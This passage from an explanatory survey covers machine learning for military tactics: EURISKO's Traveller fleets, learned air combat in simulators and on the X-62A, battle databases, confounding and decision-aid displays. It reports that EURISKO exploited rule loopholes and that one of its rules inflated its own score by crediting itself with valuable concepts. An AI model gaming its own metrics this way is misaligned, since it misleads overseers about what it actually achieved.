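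SAMUEL eventually controlled real machines, though not weapons. Secretan and Schiavone (2004), in *Genetic Algorithm and Neural Network Hybrids for Controlling Mobile Robots*, summarise a 1996 experiment in which one robot learned to herd another into a "pasture". The learned rules succeeded 86 per cent of the time in simulation and 67 per cent of the time on the real robots. The failures on the real robots included communication faults and cases in which the "shepherd" lost contact with the "sheep". These ordinary equipment problems reduced the success rate by almost a quarter, even though the task was slow and the opponent harmless.

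### New manoeuvres for fighters

SAMUEL bred whole plans, while a related kind of program, the learning classifier system, applies the genetic algorithm to individual rules, which compete and combine within a single population. In the 1990s, researchers used one to look for new ways of flying a fighter. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes the project, which concentrated on combat at a high angle of attack. At such angles, the aircraft's nose points well away from its direction of travel, and some advanced fighters can turn in unusual ways.

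The group wanted new tactics for people to study and did not intend the program to fly an aircraft. This makes a flawed simulation less dangerous. A manoeuvre that works only because of a simulator error wastes a pilot's time, but the pilot can discard it before anyone tries it in the air.

The later work also let both sides learn. In SAMUEL's dogfights the opponent followed fixed rules, so a learner could succeed by finding one weakness and using it every time. An opponent that also learns can correct that weakness, and the first side then has to find a better tactic. But two-sided learning does not correct errors in the simulated aircraft, because both sides can exploit them.

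### A fleet made of loopholes

The best-known example of a learner exploiting a simulation is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that designed fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Players had to choose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, and the rules ran to well over a hundred pages. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explained how the program found its designs.

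Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of about twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet's design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into candidate design rules, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. The surviving rules guided the next changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program fought about 10,000 battles.

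EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its rivals had about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships and destroyed all 20 of the enemy's. It also had a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If a battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, and several opponents resigned after a round or two.

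Many of the program's ideas depended on quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit still left enough people, 100, to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of its work might apply to real naval design.

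These loopholes, like SAMUEL's timed turn, were good solutions to the problem the program was given. In a game, the written rules are the target environment, so exploiting them is a fair way to win. But a navy that used the same method with a simulation of real ships would get a fleet adapted to the simulation's mistakes.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs during a battle. Many of EURISKO's designs became useless, but most of its general lessons about the game still held. One was to choose values just short of extreme. The program soon designed a fleet of very fast ships with no armour, and won again. Johnson reports that the organisers then asked Lenat not to come back. The general lessons survived the change in conditions better than the finished designs did, although the new game was still a version of the old one.

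The program's share of the credit for the victory is uncertain. Lenat looked through its results about every twelve hours of machine time, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent. A somewhat less extreme version of the same fleet came second in 1981, so human players could also arrive at the idea. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of the new rules, also noted that missile-armed "Rocks" had beaten the sleek "Star Destroyers" that many had expected to win.

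EURISKO could also exploit its own scoring. The program scored each concept's worth and recorded which rule had created it. Johnson describes a rule whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered itself as their creator. Lenat noticed this because he was reading the output. Judged by its score alone, the rule would have seemed one of the program's best.

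### Learned air combat in real aircraft

ALPHA, a later program that learned air combat in simulation, originated at the University of Cincinnati. It combined genetic algorithms with fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with loose categories such as "close" or "fast". It split each decision into smaller ones and considered only the variables relevant to each. New Atlas reports that ALPHA beat human pilots in a simulator even when its aircraft were slower and its weapons inferior, and that it ran on $500 worth of computer hardware.

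Other developers turned to reinforcement learning. It addresses the same problem as SAMUEL, how to choose the series of actions that earns the highest payoff, but it usually stores what it has learned in a neural network's many numerical settings rather than in readable rules. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, which also took place in a simulator, a reinforcement-learning agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none.

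The US Air Force has since tried AI agents in flight on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 whose software can make it handle like other aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023) announced that an agent had flown it for more than 17 hours and called this the first use of AI on a tactical aircraft.

In 2025 a project called Have Remy used the X-62A for the task SAMUEL had practised 35 years earlier, evading missiles. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train an agent for it. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the students took part in the agent's development, simulation and flights. They helped shape the training, which, according to Defence Industry Europe, included billions of simulated missions, compared with 400,000 engagements in one long SAMUEL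 run.

In the flight tests, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, a pilot took the X-62A up, used a tablet computer to hand control to the agent and stood by to take it back. The aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and manoeuvred to evade it. "The pilot didn't have to do anything," the head of Skunk Works told reporters, according to Defense One (2026). First Lieutenant James Wang, who rode in the front seat on one of these flights, told Aerospace America that it was "extremely nauseating".

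Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports over 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agent learned in simulation also worked in the air. This is the developer's own judgement. The flights could show that a real aircraft responded to the agent's commands much as the simulated one had, but because the missile was still simulated, they could not show whether the agent would escape a real missile that behaved differently from the model.

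The project addressed the gap between simulation and flight. Defence Industry Europe reports that the students gave feedback on new algorithms for measuring how closely the aircraft's real performance matched the simulation. When the agent did something unexpected in the air, engineers could recreate it in simulation, correct the agent, test the new version and send it to the aircraft within hours. SAMUEL's designers proposed a similar arrangement, in which learning runs in the background and produces an updated plan for use. Approval is harder under this arrangement because the agent may change from one flight to the next.

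The next tests replaced some of the simulated inputs with real ones. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced in August that an agent had carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) identifies the target as a piloted T-38 jet. The agent located it using data from an operational infrared sensor, so it had to handle the sensor's real errors, which SAMUEL's designers could only imitate with random numbers.

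An intercept is a narrower task than a dogfight because it aims to bring one aircraft into position against another. The 27 intercepts are therefore good evidence that an agent can work from real sensor data, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat against an opponent who is trying to win. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the campaign included other companies' software and flight safety constraints, and that it was put together within three months. The planned upgrades include a modern radar, more computing power and communications that would let the X-62A operate with other aircraft.

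## How much can past battles teach about the next one?

Records of past battles reflect real enemies, weather and frightened soldiers, so a system that learns tactics might pick up things from them that no simulator includes. But historians have to reconstruct each battle from whatever papers survive, and nobody can fight it again to see how another tactic would have done.

### What the databases hold

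The battlefield advisor took its cases from the work of Trevor Dupuy, whose companies spent decades turning battle records into numbers. Their Land Warfare Data Base had about 600 engagements. The Dupuy Institute, which continues the work, has since divided the collection by size of unit and added to it. The Dupuy Institute's *Battalion and Company Level Data Bases* (2019) gives these totals:

| Collection | Engagements | Period |
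|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 752 | 1904–1991 |
| Battalions | 127 | 1918–1991 |
| Companies | 98 | 1914–2000 |
| Earlier battles | 243 | 1600–1900 |

Of the 752 division-level engagements, 657 come from the Second World War, including 141 from Italy and 192 from two weeks of fighting in the Battle of Kursk. Another 51 come from the Arab-Israeli wars and 15 from the Gulf War of 1991. None come from the Korean or Vietnam wars.

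The available records explain much of this imbalance. The researchers need records from both sides, and since 1945 at least one side has usually kept its files closed. Smaller units also leave poorer records. From the Kursk archives, researchers have reconstructed 192 engagements between divisions but none yet between battalions.

Taylor (1997), in *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*, explains that the original documents were incomplete and inconsistent, so compiling an entry took military judgement to fill the gaps and reconcile conflicting accounts. Even the strength of each side is a calculated value. Dupuy scored every type of weapon for lethality, combined the scores with the numbers of weapons, and adjusted the result for terrain, posture, surprise and similar circumstances.

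Taylor defended this method, but he accepted that the scores were arbitrary and insisted that they worked only if everyone calculated strength the same way. He complained that two large combat models used Dupuy's results but not Dupuy's scoring. A case-based advisor could go wrong in the same way, because a two-to-one advantage on Dupuy's scale might be three to one on the scale an officer uses.

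### How well did the models pick winners?

In *The First Test of the TNDM Battalion-Level Validations*, Lawrence (1997) checked the TNDM, the successor to Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model, against 76 small engagements fought between 1918 and 1983. Historians had assembled the data earlier for other purposes. Nobody tuned the model to these battles beforehand, except that the testers multiplied casualties by four for the First World War. But Lawrence worked for the institute that sold the model.

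His team ran the model twice for each battle. In the first run, they assumed both sides' troops were equally good, and the model picked the right result in 68 per cent of cases. The team then compared the prediction with what had happened and calculated a "combat effectiveness value", a factor for how much better one side had fought. The second run included this factor and was right in 84 per cent of cases.

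The 84 per cent does not measure how well the model forecasts, because the factor came from the same outcome it then helped to predict. Lawrence recognised this. He argued that the values would be meaningful if the same troops received similar ones in battle after battle, and he found some consistency. Other values were hard to believe. The model could reproduce the American victory at Chaudun in 1918 only with a value for the Americans that Lawrence called "outrageously high".

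Always picking the larger side would have predicted the winner in 51 of the 76 battles, or 67 per cent, and the model's first run did barely better. That rule worked for 87 per cent of the Second World War battles but only 47 per cent of the later ones. The model did best on the later battles, so its other factors may have captured something that force size alone did not. But its best figure for those battles, 97 per cent, comes from the second run.

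Errors in the records can distort these values. In an article that Lawrence's institute published in 1998, Richard Anderson rechecked the entry for the Allied landing at Salerno in 1943. The database gave the Allies 846 artillery pieces, but Anderson could account for only about 440. The database's German figure of 394 was much closer to his count of about 342. The inflated Allied total makes it look as if the Germans held out against far more guns than the Allies had. A model fitted to it will therefore overrate German troops, and a learner that searched these records for successful defensive tactics would overrate whatever the Germans did there.

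### The Oak Ridge studies

Analysts at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, looked for simpler patterns in a larger set of battles. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, combined Dupuy's database with several others. The result covered more than 850 battles, the oldest from 280 BC. Hartley treated everything except the number of troops as random and looked for the formula that best fitted the casualties:

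attacker's loss rate = A × *x*^0.75 × *y*^0.40

defender's loss rate = B × *x*^0.40 × *y*^0.75

Here *x* is the number of attackers, *y* is the number of defenders, and A and B differ from battle to battle. A side's losses rise by about a third when the enemy's numbers double and by about two thirds when its own numbers double. Many combat models instead used a "square law", under which a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it.

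Hartley found much the same pattern across different centuries and sizes of battle. The two formulas accounted for about two thirds of the variation in casualties, measured on a logarithmic scale. This fit is less impressive because the battles ranged from a few thousand troops to hundreds of thousands, and almost any formula that includes size will predict heavier losses in the bigger ones. A system that learns tactics must learn the effects of the plan, the ground and the quality of the troops, but the formulas combine all of these in A and B.

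Hartley also compared the square law with his own formula using records of a single battle, Iwo Jima, and found that they fitted about equally well. He had daily figures for American casualties, but only starting and final strengths for the Japanese.

He also tested a rule for telling who had won. If *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the two sides' starting strengths and *x* and *y* are what remained at the end, the rule calculates

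*v* = ln [ (1 − (*x*/*x*₀)²) / (1 − (*y*/*y*₀)²) ]

The value *v* is negative when the defender has lost the larger share of its force, which suggests that the attacker won. For example, if 10,000 attackers and 5,000 defenders each lose 1,000 troops, *v* is about −0.64. Attackers won about 80 per cent of the battles with *v* near that value, and about half of those with *v* close to zero. The rule "predicts" victory only in a statistical sense, because it uses casualty figures that no commander has before the battle.

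A later spreadsheet could forecast future battles. *Users' Guide to the Oak Ridge Spreadsheet Battle Model* (Hartley, 1991) describes how a user entered the forces, one of six types of attack plan, and ratings from −2 to +2 for factors such as morale. A leadership rating of +2 meant a commander comparable to Napoleon. The guide's example, dated 16 January 1991, has 413,000 attackers facing 510,000 defenders in the Gulf, where war began the next day. Hartley expected the spreadsheet to forecast better than the alternatives, but warned that its forecasts would contain inaccuracies and that parts of it used sparse data.

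### Too few battles, and the wrong mixture

Six hundred battles may be enough to relate casualties to troop numbers, but they are far too few for most questions about tactics. A learner that compares the six attack plans in the Oak Ridge spreadsheet across only three levels of relative strength, three defensive postures and two kinds of terrain has 108 combinations to consider. If the battles were spread evenly, each combination would have five or six, but in practice many would have none.

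The battles are also a poor sample of the fighting a commander might face. Lawrence admitted that his researchers "grabbed whatever had been done and whatever else was conveniently available". A program trained on his Second World War battles would learn to predict a win for the larger side nearly every time, and it would then do badly on his later battles.

Commanders also decide which battles take place. A weak force that slips away at night leaves no entry in a database of battles. The weak forces that do appear may have had a special reason to fight, such as a strong position or no way out, so their results may not apply to a weak force that can still choose whether to fight.

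### What would the other tactic have done?

A battle record gives the outcome only for the tactic the commander used. Nobody knows what would have happened if the same troops had attacked differently. A learning system has to estimate that from other battles, in which other commanders chose their tactics for their own reasons.

In this invented example, 200 commanders chose between a frontal assault and an envelopment, which is an attack around the enemy's flank.

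| | Envelopment | Frontal assault |
|---|---|---|
| Strong forces | won 64 of 80 (80%) | won 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Weak forces | won 4 of 20 (20%) | won 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All forces | won 68 of 100 (68%) | won 42 of 100 (42%) |
| With equal shares of strong and weak forces | 50% | 60% |

Envelopment does worse than frontal assault for both strong and weak forces, but it looks much better when all the battles are counted together. The totals mislead because strong forces usually chose envelopment and weak forces usually chose frontal assault, so envelopment's record includes victories that owed more to strength than to the tactic.

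This is confounding, because strength affects both the choice of tactic and the outcome. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox. To correct for strength, the analyst averages each tactic's success rates in the two groups, as if strong and weak forces had used it equally often. The adjusted rate is (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 per cent for envelopment and (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 per cent for frontal assault.

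The Battle Planner, which counted wins and losses among similar past battles, could have avoided this mistake if its search gave enough weight to strength. Otherwise, it would have mixed the two groups and might have led a student to choose the worse tactic.

Even the corrected figures may be wrong. Perhaps commanders attacked head-on mainly when scouts reported that the defenders were close to breaking, and nobody kept those reports. The extra ten percentage points would then reflect the state of the defenders, and a commander facing determined troops should not expect the same gain. Nobody could detect this from the table, because it doesn't include what the scouts knew.

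### Judging a new policy from old records

The same correction works for any rule that chooses tactics, which researchers call a policy. The method is importance weighting. Each old battle counts for more if the new policy would choose that tactic more often than the old commanders did, and for less if it would choose it less often:

estimated payoff = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)] × *r*ᵢ

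The sum runs over all *n* battles. In battle *i*, *s*ᵢ is the situation, *a*ᵢ is the tactic the commander used, and *r*ᵢ is the payoff, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. μ is the probability that the old commanders would choose that tactic in that situation, and π is the probability that the new policy would.

Take the policy "always make a frontal assault". Envelopments get a weight of zero, since the policy never chooses them. Strong forces made frontal assaults in 20 of their 100 battles, so μ is 0.2 and each of these battles has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Weak forces did so in 80 of 100, so each of theirs has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimate is

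(18 × 5 + 24 × 1.25) / 200 = 120/200 = 0.60

which matches the 60 per cent in the table. The formula is more useful when a policy chooses different tactics in different situations, or when there are too many situations to lay out in a table.

The formula fails when the old commanders never tried what the new policy recommends. If no strong force had ever attacked head-on, μ would be zero for that choice. With no such battles to give extra weight to, the formula would leave out part of the policy's results. The program could estimate that part from other situations or a simulation, but its answer would then depend on the assumptions behind the estimate, not on the records.

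Rare tactics are almost as troublesome. If only one strong force in 100 had attacked head-on, that battle would have a weight of 100. A win would add 50 percentage points to the policy's estimated success rate, and a defeat would add nothing. One lucky win could therefore make a policy look excellent. This is a serious problem for a program meant to find new tactics, because those are the tactics the records contain least about.

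### New weapons

Both the averaging and the weighting assume that a tactic will work as well in the next war as it did in the last. They can correct for a change in the mix of situations. If 80 per cent of forces in the next war were weak, the success rates in the invented table would give 32 per cent for envelopment and 42 per cent for frontal assault. But if the enemy acquires drones that can spot a flanking column an hour before it arrives, the 80 per cent success rate for envelopment by strong forces is out of date. SAMUEL's plans failed similarly when the missile's starting speed changed.

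Hartley wrote in 1990 that even if a model reproduced every battle in history, a weapon introduced the following year might change the nature of war. But he thought that most new weapons changed only part of it, and his formula for casualties had held up over a long period. Lawrence found that the TNDM, which Dupuy designed for combat since 1939, did worst on the First World War, and concluded that warfare had changed more between 1918 and 1939 than in the following fifty years.

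A broad relationship between troop numbers and losses may still hold after a change that makes a specific tactic ineffective, but a commander asking for advice usually needs a specific tactic.

### An enemy who learns too

An enemy, unlike the weather, changes in response to being studied. A tactic that worked in the past may stop working because one side has begun to rely on it.

Suppose an attacker can strike the enemy's front or flank, and the defender must place its reserves at one or the other. The attacker's chances of winning, again invented, are:

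| | Reserves at the front | Reserves at the flank |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the flank | 80% | 30% |
| Attack the front | 40% | 60% |

In the old records, defenders kept their reserves at the front 80 per cent of the time. Flank attacks therefore succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for frontal attacks. A learner trained on these records recommends a flank attack every time. Once the defender notices and moves its reserves to the flank, the success rate of flank attacks falls to 30 per cent.

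Game theory offers a safer choice. If the attacker picks at random and strikes the flank two times in seven, it wins about 51 per cent of the time wherever the reserves are. That is much less than the 70 per cent in the records, but the defender can't reduce it by learning the attacker's habits. This mix is the best policy here, although the records make the flank attack look far superior. Calculating it requires the whole table, including results against defences that the enemy has rarely used so far.

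An enemy can also plant false evidence. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft, inflatable tanks and fake radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. If a program learns from false evidence, the deception can affect every later recommendation as well as the next decision. An enemy might let attacks from the west succeed against cheap decoys until the program starts to favor that approach, and then defend it properly. The program would have learned a false lesson even though every recorded outcome was accurate.

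### Five million frames from Ukraine

Drones have greatly increased the supply of battle data, since most carry a camera and the footage can be stored. Ukraine's forces combine reports and video in a battle-management system called DELTA. According to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, troops logged over 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, and in one year DELTA collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements. That is about a thousand times the number of entries in the Dupuy Institute's division-level database, although each report covers a much smaller event.

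Ukraine has been opening this material to developers. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system on which allies could train their software (The Decoder, *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*). In March he said a platform was ready and the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). The platform, Avengers Labs, later opened to Ukrainian companies. A separate collection, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on pictures of flying targets. Developers of interceptor drones use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

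The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced an agreement of 24 August that made Britain the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to apply, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Companies train their models inside a secure environment and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay. In return for free access, companies must give Ukraine's forces licences for the resulting software, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*.

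The size of the collection depends on what one counts. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that Avengers Labs has 5 million annotated frames, which are single pictures with the objects in them marked and named. At 25 frames a second, they would last about 56 hours. Slovo i Dilo reports more than 5 million videos, which would be far more footage. The Decoder's "millions of hours" refers to all of Ukraine's drone footage, most of which is presumably not annotated. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that another dataset, for NATO and Ukrainian users, gained over 500,000 hours of footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, names Enabled Intelligence as the company working with that footage.

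These totals come mainly from officials and companies that could benefit from reporting large numbers. Fedorov called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealing with other countries.

Most of the labelled material also trains programs to recognise objects rather than choose tactics. A frame with a box around a tank helps a program recognise tanks, but not decide whether to attack them. The ministry claims that its detector finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but does not explain how anyone counted the targets that neither the detector nor a person noticed.

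The strike reports are closer to what a system learning tactics needs, because they connect an action with a result. Slovo i Dilo also mentions two apparently tactical models that Ukraine and NATO developed, one to predict Russian drone attacks and one to help plan artillery operations.

### What more data can fix

Ukraine now has enough reports of common events, such as drone strikes on vehicles, that an analyst can compare day with night or one type of target with another and still have thousands of reports in each group. But the reports come from one war and mostly from one side's cameras. Units also have incentives to report some things more than others. Under the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, they can earn points for finding targets more than 20 kilometres beyond the line of contact, and further points if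 a strike on the target is confirmed. A search that finds nothing may be just as useful for training a model, but a crew has less reason to report it.

More data helps only partly with the problem of untried tactics. With hundreds of thousands of strikes, even an unusual method may appear often enough to judge, so fewer battles will have extreme weights, but a method that no crew has tried still has no record. More data also doesn't remove confounding. If a million reports omit why the operator chose a target, the resulting estimate will be very precise but may be wrong. Recording the operator's reasons would help. Choosing at random between tactics that commanders consider equally good would also help, because the choice would then not depend on the circumstances.

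Fresh data helps a program keep up with changing weapons, and the ministry adds to its collection continually. Foreign companies benefit less because they receive the data after a delay. Slovo i Dilo reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned that Ukrainian data may be less useful in conflicts with other weapons and equipment. One company claimed a false-positive rate below 5 per cent, but that figure came from training, so it doesn't show how well the company's program would work in a different war.

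Rapid updates also shorten the time an enemy's new trick goes unnoticed. But the enemy can still invent others, and rapid updates let its deceptions influence the program sooner. If annotators mistake a well-made decoy for a tank, training on more pictures of it will make the program more confident in the mistake.

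## How should a recommendation be shown to the operator?

A program that has learned from decoys may recommend attacking another decoy, and the officer who receives the advice may have only a screen to judge it by. The screen's layout affects which of the program's mistakes the officer can catch. Early tactical systems gave advice in four main forms.

| Form of advice | What the operator can check | What stays hidden |
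|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases with their outcomes | whether the old situation resembles the present one, and what happened in it | cases the search missed, and the reasons for the outcome |
| A readable rule with its strength | whether the rule's conditions hold and its action makes sense | how many trials produced the strength, and how realistic they were |
| A ranked list of courses of action | the alternatives, and how far apart their scores are | how the score trades one aim against another, and plans the program never generated |
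| A single answer | whether the answer is plainly impossible | the alternatives, the margin and the evidence |

A single answer suits decisions that leave no time for reading, such as turning to evade a missile. Somebody then has to test the program's advice beforehand, because the pilot can't check it in the cockpit.

SAMUEL's rules are readable enough for a pilot to judge. A pilot can see that a rule recommends a 90-degree left turn against a missile at medium range, and object if that makes no sense. The rule's strength is less informative, because a rule that saves the plane half the time can have the same strength as one that never does. The pilot would learn more from a count, such as "escaped in 410 of 500 simulated engagements".

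Programs that chain rules together can also show how they reached a conclusion. May, Shaket and Leal (1979), in *Knowledgeable Opponent Models for Enemy Submarine Tactics in Training Simulators*, point out that a user can run such a chain backwards by naming a conclusion, and the program then lists the facts that would support it. An officer who doubts a recommended ambush could use this to find out which reports the recommendation depends on. Tables of probabilities are harder to question because, as May and colleagues note, it is difficult to find the entry behind a particular action and give it a tactical meaning.

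*Applications of Adaptive Programming Technology to Command Group Training and Performance Improvement* claimed that a visible line of reasoning would make users accept the system more readily and give them some indication of whether its answers were valid. But users can accept the system without being able to tell whether an answer is valid, because a chain of sound rules looks just as orderly when it starts from a false scouting report as when it starts from a true one. The display should therefore also show where each fact came from and how old it is.

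### Past battles side by side

Cognitive Systems built a comparison screen for its battlefield advisor that showed the five best matches in the library side by side. The top rows listed what the commanders had done and how the battles had ended, and the rows below listed the fields that the program ranked as most important. Riesbeck describes this as a screen for the expert who was setting up the library. Ordinary users saw the similar battles as filled-in forms that included the actions and outcomes.

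The columns make differences easy to see. An officer reading across the posture row would notice that the present defenders have dug in and those in the best match had not, which a list of five similarity scores would not show. But the order of the rows suits the expert better than the officer. Someone who has just read "attacker won" may give too little weight to the differences further down, so a planner's version might work better with the outcome last.

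Janet Kolodner, a leading researcher in case-based reasoning, gave the main argument for presenting advice this way. People reason well from a past case once they have it in front of them, but they often fail to remember the right one. Computers are good at retrieving cases, so they should supply them for the person to use in making the decision. Riesbeck similarly argued that a tax-advice program would be very helpful even if it did no tax calculations and only showed its user the forms of people in very similar circumstances.

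A program that only retrieves past battles still influences the officer's decision, because the five battles it picks out of 600 determine much of what the officer will think about. If all five commanders attacked head-on, the officer may never consider going around the flank. The program could reduce this risk by showing the most similar battle for each tactic, along with the most similar defeat.

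### A precedent is not an explanation

When a case-based system bases its advice on a past plan, the officer needs to know where the advice came from, why the old plan worked, and whether it would work again. DARPA claimed that such systems would make explanations trivial to generate, because the program only has to show the cases it used, but showing the cases explains only where the advice came from.

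The invented attack from the worked example illustrates the difference. The closest match was Battle A, a victory at the same two-to-one odds, just ahead of Battle B, a defeat at four to one against a fortified position. Now suppose the officer asks for and receives another 6,000 troops, which raises the odds to three to one. By the same formula, Battle A's score falls from 0.76 to 0.63 and Battle B's rises from 0.74 to 0.84. The program now shows a defeat as the closest precedent, even though the officer's odds have improved.

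The search worked correctly, because three to one is closer to four to one than to two to one on the scale the formula uses. But an officer who took the case as an explanation would conclude that extra troops make the attack more likely to fail. The attacker in Battle B lost for some other reason, perhaps the fortifications, and the program cannot identify which of the battle's features mattered.

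A library can include explanations if somebody writes them. Riesbeck's form had space for an analysis of why a battle went as it did. The program can then display that analysis next to the outcome, but its quality depends on the expert, and another expert might have given a different reason. The display should make clear that the analysis is one person's judgement, while the troop numbers come from the battle records.

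### Aids that learned the operator's preferences

In the 1970s, the company Perceptronics developed programs that learned what their operators valued and used this to advise them. Davis, Weisbrod and colleagues (1975), in *Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes*, tested one called ADDAM. The operator placed remote sensors to track a simulated fishing fleet, a task that resembled searching for a submarine.

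ADDAM assumed that an operator chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × the operator's utility for it)

The sum runs over the action's possible outcomes. A utility is a number that represents how much the operator wants an outcome. Before each decision, ADDAM predicted what the operator would do. If the operator did something else, the program adjusted the utilities to make the operator's actual choice more likely in its next prediction. Most of the adjustment typically took only five decisions. The operator didn't have to answer questions about preferences, or even know that the program was estimating them.

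Once ADDAM had learned the utilities, it could recommend the action that served them best. This can be useful because the program does not misjudge the odds or choose differently in identical situations, as a tired or hurried operator may.

Davis and colleagues recruited twelve men from Naval Reserve units. After three training sessions, they randomly assigned six of the men to receive recommendations in a fourth. These six came closer to the maximum expected utility than the other six, varied much less from one another and made more decisions. All three differences were statistically significant, although the groups were very small.

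The researchers concluded that the aid "markedly improves decision making performance". But they calculated the maximum score from each operator's own estimated utilities, so the study mainly shows that people who received advice based on their past choices acted more consistently with those choices. An operator who placed too little value on finding the fleet could have scored perfectly while losing track of it. The study gives good evidence that the aid made operators faster and more consistent, but much weaker evidence that it made their decisions better.

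A related method in May and colleagues' report shows how a person's habits can turn into advice. It describes each action by a few attributes, such as how much information it brings, and multiplies each attribute by a weight learned from watching a person choose. May and colleagues wanted to use the method to make simulated enemy submarines behave as if an instructor were steering them, so copying a person was the aim.

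Suppose instead that the program advises a submarine captain who can either search with active sonar, which gives accurate information but reveals the submarine, or listen passively. Say the program starts with a weight of 0.6 for information and 0.4 for concealment.

| | Information | Concealment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sonar | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Passive listening | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

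The program predicts active sonar, but the captain chooses passive listening. For each attribute, a simple correction subtracts the predicted action's value from the chosen action's value, multiplies the difference by a fraction, here 0.2, and adds the result to the weight. The weight for information becomes 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.52, and the weight for concealment becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.50. Passive listening now has the higher score.

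The next time the captain is in this position, the program will recommend listening passively. If the captain tends to be too cautious, the recommendation will repeat that fault, and the score beside it will look like independent support. The calculation never used the result of the first search, so the weights would be the same even if the enemy had escaped.

An earlier trial of ADDAM suggests that how much operators know about the advice matters. College students who knew that the program adapted to them became more consistent with the model, while the aid seemed to exaggerate individual differences among students who did not know this. With only three students in each group, the trial was too small to settle the question, but telling operators that a recommendation comes from their own past choices takes almost no effort.

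Davis and colleagues also suggested comparing an operator's values with the organisation's standards. In the submarine example, the screen could show that the captain gives concealment more weight than the navy's doctrine does. The captain may have good reasons for this, but would notice the difference.

Perceptronics continued to develop these aids for anti-submarine warfare. *Studies and Application of Adaptive Decision Aiding in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, by Leal, Chen and colleagues, describes a project meant to help the tactical coordination officer aboard the Navy's P-3 aircraft.

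The company later planned an aid that would give users reasons to reconsider their plans. *The Design and Development of an Intelligent Planning Aid* (Andriole, 1986) describes this program, TACPLAN, which was for Army staff officers planning a defence. Andriole's team first videotaped six officers working on planning problems at the Army War College. The design included a "challenger" that would test an officer's plan by showing examples, alternative plans and planning rules. When time was short, it could help the officer plan faster instead. The challenger was still a goal for the project's next phase, so its value had not been tested, but it would have encouraged officers to rethink habits that ADDAM would have reinforced.

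### Lessons delivered during planning

A recommendation also has to reach the operator to be useful. American forces keep large archives of lessons from past operations, because officers usually have to write detailed reports on what they did and what they would recommend. Weber, Aha and colleagues reported around 2000, in *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, that potential users considered most of these archives useless. They based this on interviews with many active and retired officers, civilian employees and contractors, but don't say how many people they interviewed or what share held this view.

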